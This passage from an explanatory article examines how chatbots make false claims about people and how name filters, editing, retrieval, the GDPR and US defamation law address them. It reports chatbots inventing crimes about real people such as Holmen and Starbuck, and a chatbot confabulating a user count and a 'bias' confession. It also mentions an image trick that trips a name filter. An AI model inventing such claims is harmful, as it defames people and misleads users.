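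Suppressing the false answer is no better. Suppose a model with no information about Venn gives "defendant" a probability of 40 percent, "witness" 30 percent, "lawyer" 20 percent and "reporter" 10 percent. If training removes "defendant" and the other answers keep their proportions, "witness", which is also false, rises to 50 percent, and the correct answer, "reporter", rises to only 17 percent.

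Of the five causes of false claims, editing is best suited to a false source that the model learned in training, because the error is then in the weights. If the model has merged Venn with the accountant, an edit at their shared name may change what it says about both women. If it has drifted from her name to a strong association with the conviction, an edit may override that association for some wordings but not others. If it has swapped her with Roake while reading an article, adding a new fact about Venn won't prevent the same error about another reporter whose byline appears above a guilty verdict.

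## Correcting a claim outside the weights, and what the law requires

Model editing and unlearning try to change what the weights hold about Orla Venn. A company could instead stop its chatbot from printing her name, train the model to decline when it lacks the answer, or have the chatbot look up sources before it answers. Training a model to decline also adjusts the weights, but it is meant to change whether the model answers rather than any fact about her.

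### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off and showed an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. Five other names had the same effect, including that of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to bribery. Hood's dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and the first name filter may date from then. The name of Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert who had written about how to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted, was also blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI met his request by blocking his name.

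OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and removed the block. The block had affected everyone with that name, because a filter compares strings regardless of whom they refer to. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer.

One real David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already suffered from this kind of matching because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), the professor had trips disrupted and payments frozen until he died in 2023. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether either man had anything to do with the block. After the block was removed, Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT said the name could refer to several people and asked for more context, which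 is a better response to an ambiguous name than no answer.

A filter also misses false claims that don't use the name. If a chatbot writes that "the court reporter at the Roake trial" was convicted, the sentence doesn't contain the blocked name. The filter doesn't change the model, and Ars Technica notes that the blocked names still worked for developers who used OpenAI's models directly. People can also abuse a block. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put "David Mayer" in faint type in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image.

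### Declining, or looking it up

A model that has learned nothing about someone should say so. Training can encourage this, but Cheang and colleagues found that it works much better for errors that don't depend on the person's name than for errors based on an association with it. Such training would therefore be more likely to stop a model from inventing a birthplace for Venn than from inventing a conviction based on her link with the Roake trial. It can also make a model withhold facts it would have got right.

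Giving a model sources helps with both kinds of error. In Hu, Tong and colleagues' test on similar scientists, most errors disappeared once the models had both profiles. But the researchers supplied the right profiles, whereas a chatbot has to find them. It may find nothing about Venn, or only an article about the accountant instead. Searching also doesn't change the weights, so an old error can return when search is switched off.

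A filter hides errors of every kind, as long as the name appears. The other two remedies depend on the cause:

| Cause of the false claim | Training to decline | Answering from sources |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Most useful here | Works if the chatbot finds a source about the right person |
| Merging namesakes | May fail if the shared name is familiar | Helps if the sources identify each person, but can also cause the error |
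| Drifting to a strong association | Often fails | Helps if a source states the true fact |
| Swapping roles | Little help, since the model has a text to answer from | Can cause the error |
| Repeating a false source | Little help | Can cause the error |

### The right to accurate data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see their personal data, to have it corrected (rectification) and, in some circumstances, to have it deleted (erasure). Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR's accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires organisations to keep this data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay.

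The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date but could block it for certain prompts. The claim that it couldn't correct the date is too strong, because model editing can change a single fact, though not yet reliably.

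The other complaint is about a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. He has never been accused of a crime. noyb (2025) points out that the answer got his home town and the number of his sons right. In its complaint, noyb asks the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him, and suggests a fine.

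The correct details don't prove that the weights held facts about Holmen. His home town, Trondheim, is one of Norway's largest cities. If a guess gets the town right one time in 10 and the three sons one time in 20 (both numbers are invented), it gets both right one time in 200. If thousands of people look themselves up, some will see a match like this, and they are the most likely to complain.

If the story was a guess, the weights contain no false record to erase. To make the model accurate about Holmen, OpenAI would have to teach it facts about a private man or teach it to decline to answer questions about him. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer tells the story, which noyb attributes to ChatGPT's new web search. noyb also argues that the false data may remain in the model, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over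 false murder claim* (2025), but outsiders can't check whether it does.

noyb's case pages show no published decision on either complaint. noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending on 24 November 2026. The Irish regulator now leads that case, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model. The complaint about the birth date also went to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed it as pending in December 2025.

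### Do the weights contain personal data?

European regulators agree that the GDPR can apply to what a chatbot writes about someone. They have disagreed about whether it also applies to the model. In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that it doesn't, because language models store no personal data. The argument has four steps:

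1. A tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores these fragments, which also occur in other words, but not the name.
2. Training records how tokens relate to each other, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü". These are general patterns, and the references to particular people are lost.
3. The EU's Court of Justice has treated exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's circumstances. Relations between tokens do not.
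4. Researchers have extracted training text from models, but this takes expertise and access to the training data, and may be illegal. The law counts only lawful means of identification that don't take disproportionate effort. Some matches may also be coincidences.

On this view, Venn could demand correction of the chatbot's output but not of the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that another company had unlawfully trained on personal data.

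Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected any general assumption that models are anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that models usually contain no records that someone could isolate, but holds that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in mathematical form. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their personal data from the model and very unlikely that a query could produce it, even by accident. Regulators must judge each model separately and consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

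Hamburg's first step is correct but proves little, because a model can still combine the fragments of a familiar name and recall facts about the person. A printed biography also consists of letters that occur in other books, yet it contains information about its subject.

The second step conflicts with the experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li could read made-up facts about invented people from a model's state at their names, and the model couldn't have learned those facts from general patterns of language. The third step depends on the second, since a link from a name to one person's employer points to that person's circumstances.

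The fourth step is stronger for long passages of training text. But anyone can get Barack Obama's birthplace from a chatbot without an attack, and check it without the training data. Hamburg's warning about coincidences is sound, as Holmen's case shows. Hamburg's conclusion may also be right for people like Venn, about whom a model may have learned nothing.

The EDPB's test doesn't depend on whether the single-record view is correct. If the weights link Venn's name to her newspaper, and an ordinary question elicits that link, the model isn't anonymous, even if the weights don't connect the newspaper to other facts about her. A general-purpose chatbot would probably fail the test, because it readily answers questions about well-known people in its training data. The difference between the two views matters more for what a regulator could usefully order. A single record would give engineers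 one target to correct or erase, while separate links might still surface under wordings that nobody had tested.

VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, takes a middle position. It argues that the prompt is the means of identifying someone, so whether a model holds personal data depends on which prompts are likely in a given use. On this view, the same model could hold personal data when used in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices. How to handle memorised data was still an open question in 2025, when Germany's federal regulator held a public consultation on it (BfDI, *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, 2025).

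### Fault and notice in US defamation law

US defamation law has no general accuracy principle. The person suing has to show that the defendant was at fault in communicating a false and damaging statement about them to somebody else. For a private person, fault usually means negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Neither standard requires proof of what a model's weights contain.

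Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had been accused of embezzlement. Frederick Riehl, the journalist using ChatGPT, had first pasted in text from a real lawsuit, which ChatGPT summarised accurately (Thyagarajan 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). The false claim came later in the conversation. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that it was made up (Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

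In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds, according to Haynes Boone. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the age of its training data. It also found that Walters hadn't shown fault and had no recoverable damages. On fault, the judge held that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, ABA Journal reports.

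A company can rely less on that reasoning once someone has told it about a specific error. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he complained publicly to Google in 2023 and 2024 about false claims by its chatbot, and that Google's legal department received two letters from him in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 later outputs, including false accusations of sexual assault. Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026.

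The ruling allows Starbuck to seek evidence from Google but doesn't decide whether Google is liable. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Adams distinguished Walters's case because the Georgia court had evidence about the warnings Riehl saw, whereas Google's warnings were not yet in evidence. Both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure for now, and he will eventually have to prove actual malice by the people at Google responsible for the outputs. The letters could help him prove it, but the judge hadn't seen them and didn't know which claims they mentioned.

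A company notified of one false claim may still be unable to predict the next. Four of the 22 outputs contain the false claim that Starbuck was at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, which suggests a stable association or similar prompts. Others contain unrelated accusations, such as that he shot a man in the leg. Correcting one claim wouldn't necessarily stop the others, while blocking his name would hide nearly all of them. Holding companies liable once they have been notified could therefore push them towards blocking names, the remedy that does the most harm to namesakes.

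### When a chatbot confesses

Starbuck also relies on what Google's chatbot wrote about itself. According to his complaint, it wrote that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck can't call the chatbot unreliable and also rely on what it wrote about itself. Adams allowed both statements to count for now, since it was at least possible that the chatbot tracked its users and could review its own design.

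Both statements are weak evidence. A model's weights don't change while it answers, so they can't keep a running count of its conversations. Unless Google's software gave the chatbot access to usage records, the figure is a confabulation, however precise it looks. The statement about bias is also weak because a model has no direct access to its developers' intentions, and an accusing question can make a confession the most likely continuation.

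Models' reports about themselves can be informative. Leading models' reports of which names they know are somewhat accurate, but Li and Shi could check those reports against the models' answers. Starbuck's lawyers could test the chatbot's figure by asking it how many users it had misinformed about a person who doesn't exist. If it gave another seven-digit number, the first would be very weak evidence. Google's server logs would show what the chatbot told people about Starbuck, and its internal emails might show who knew about it.
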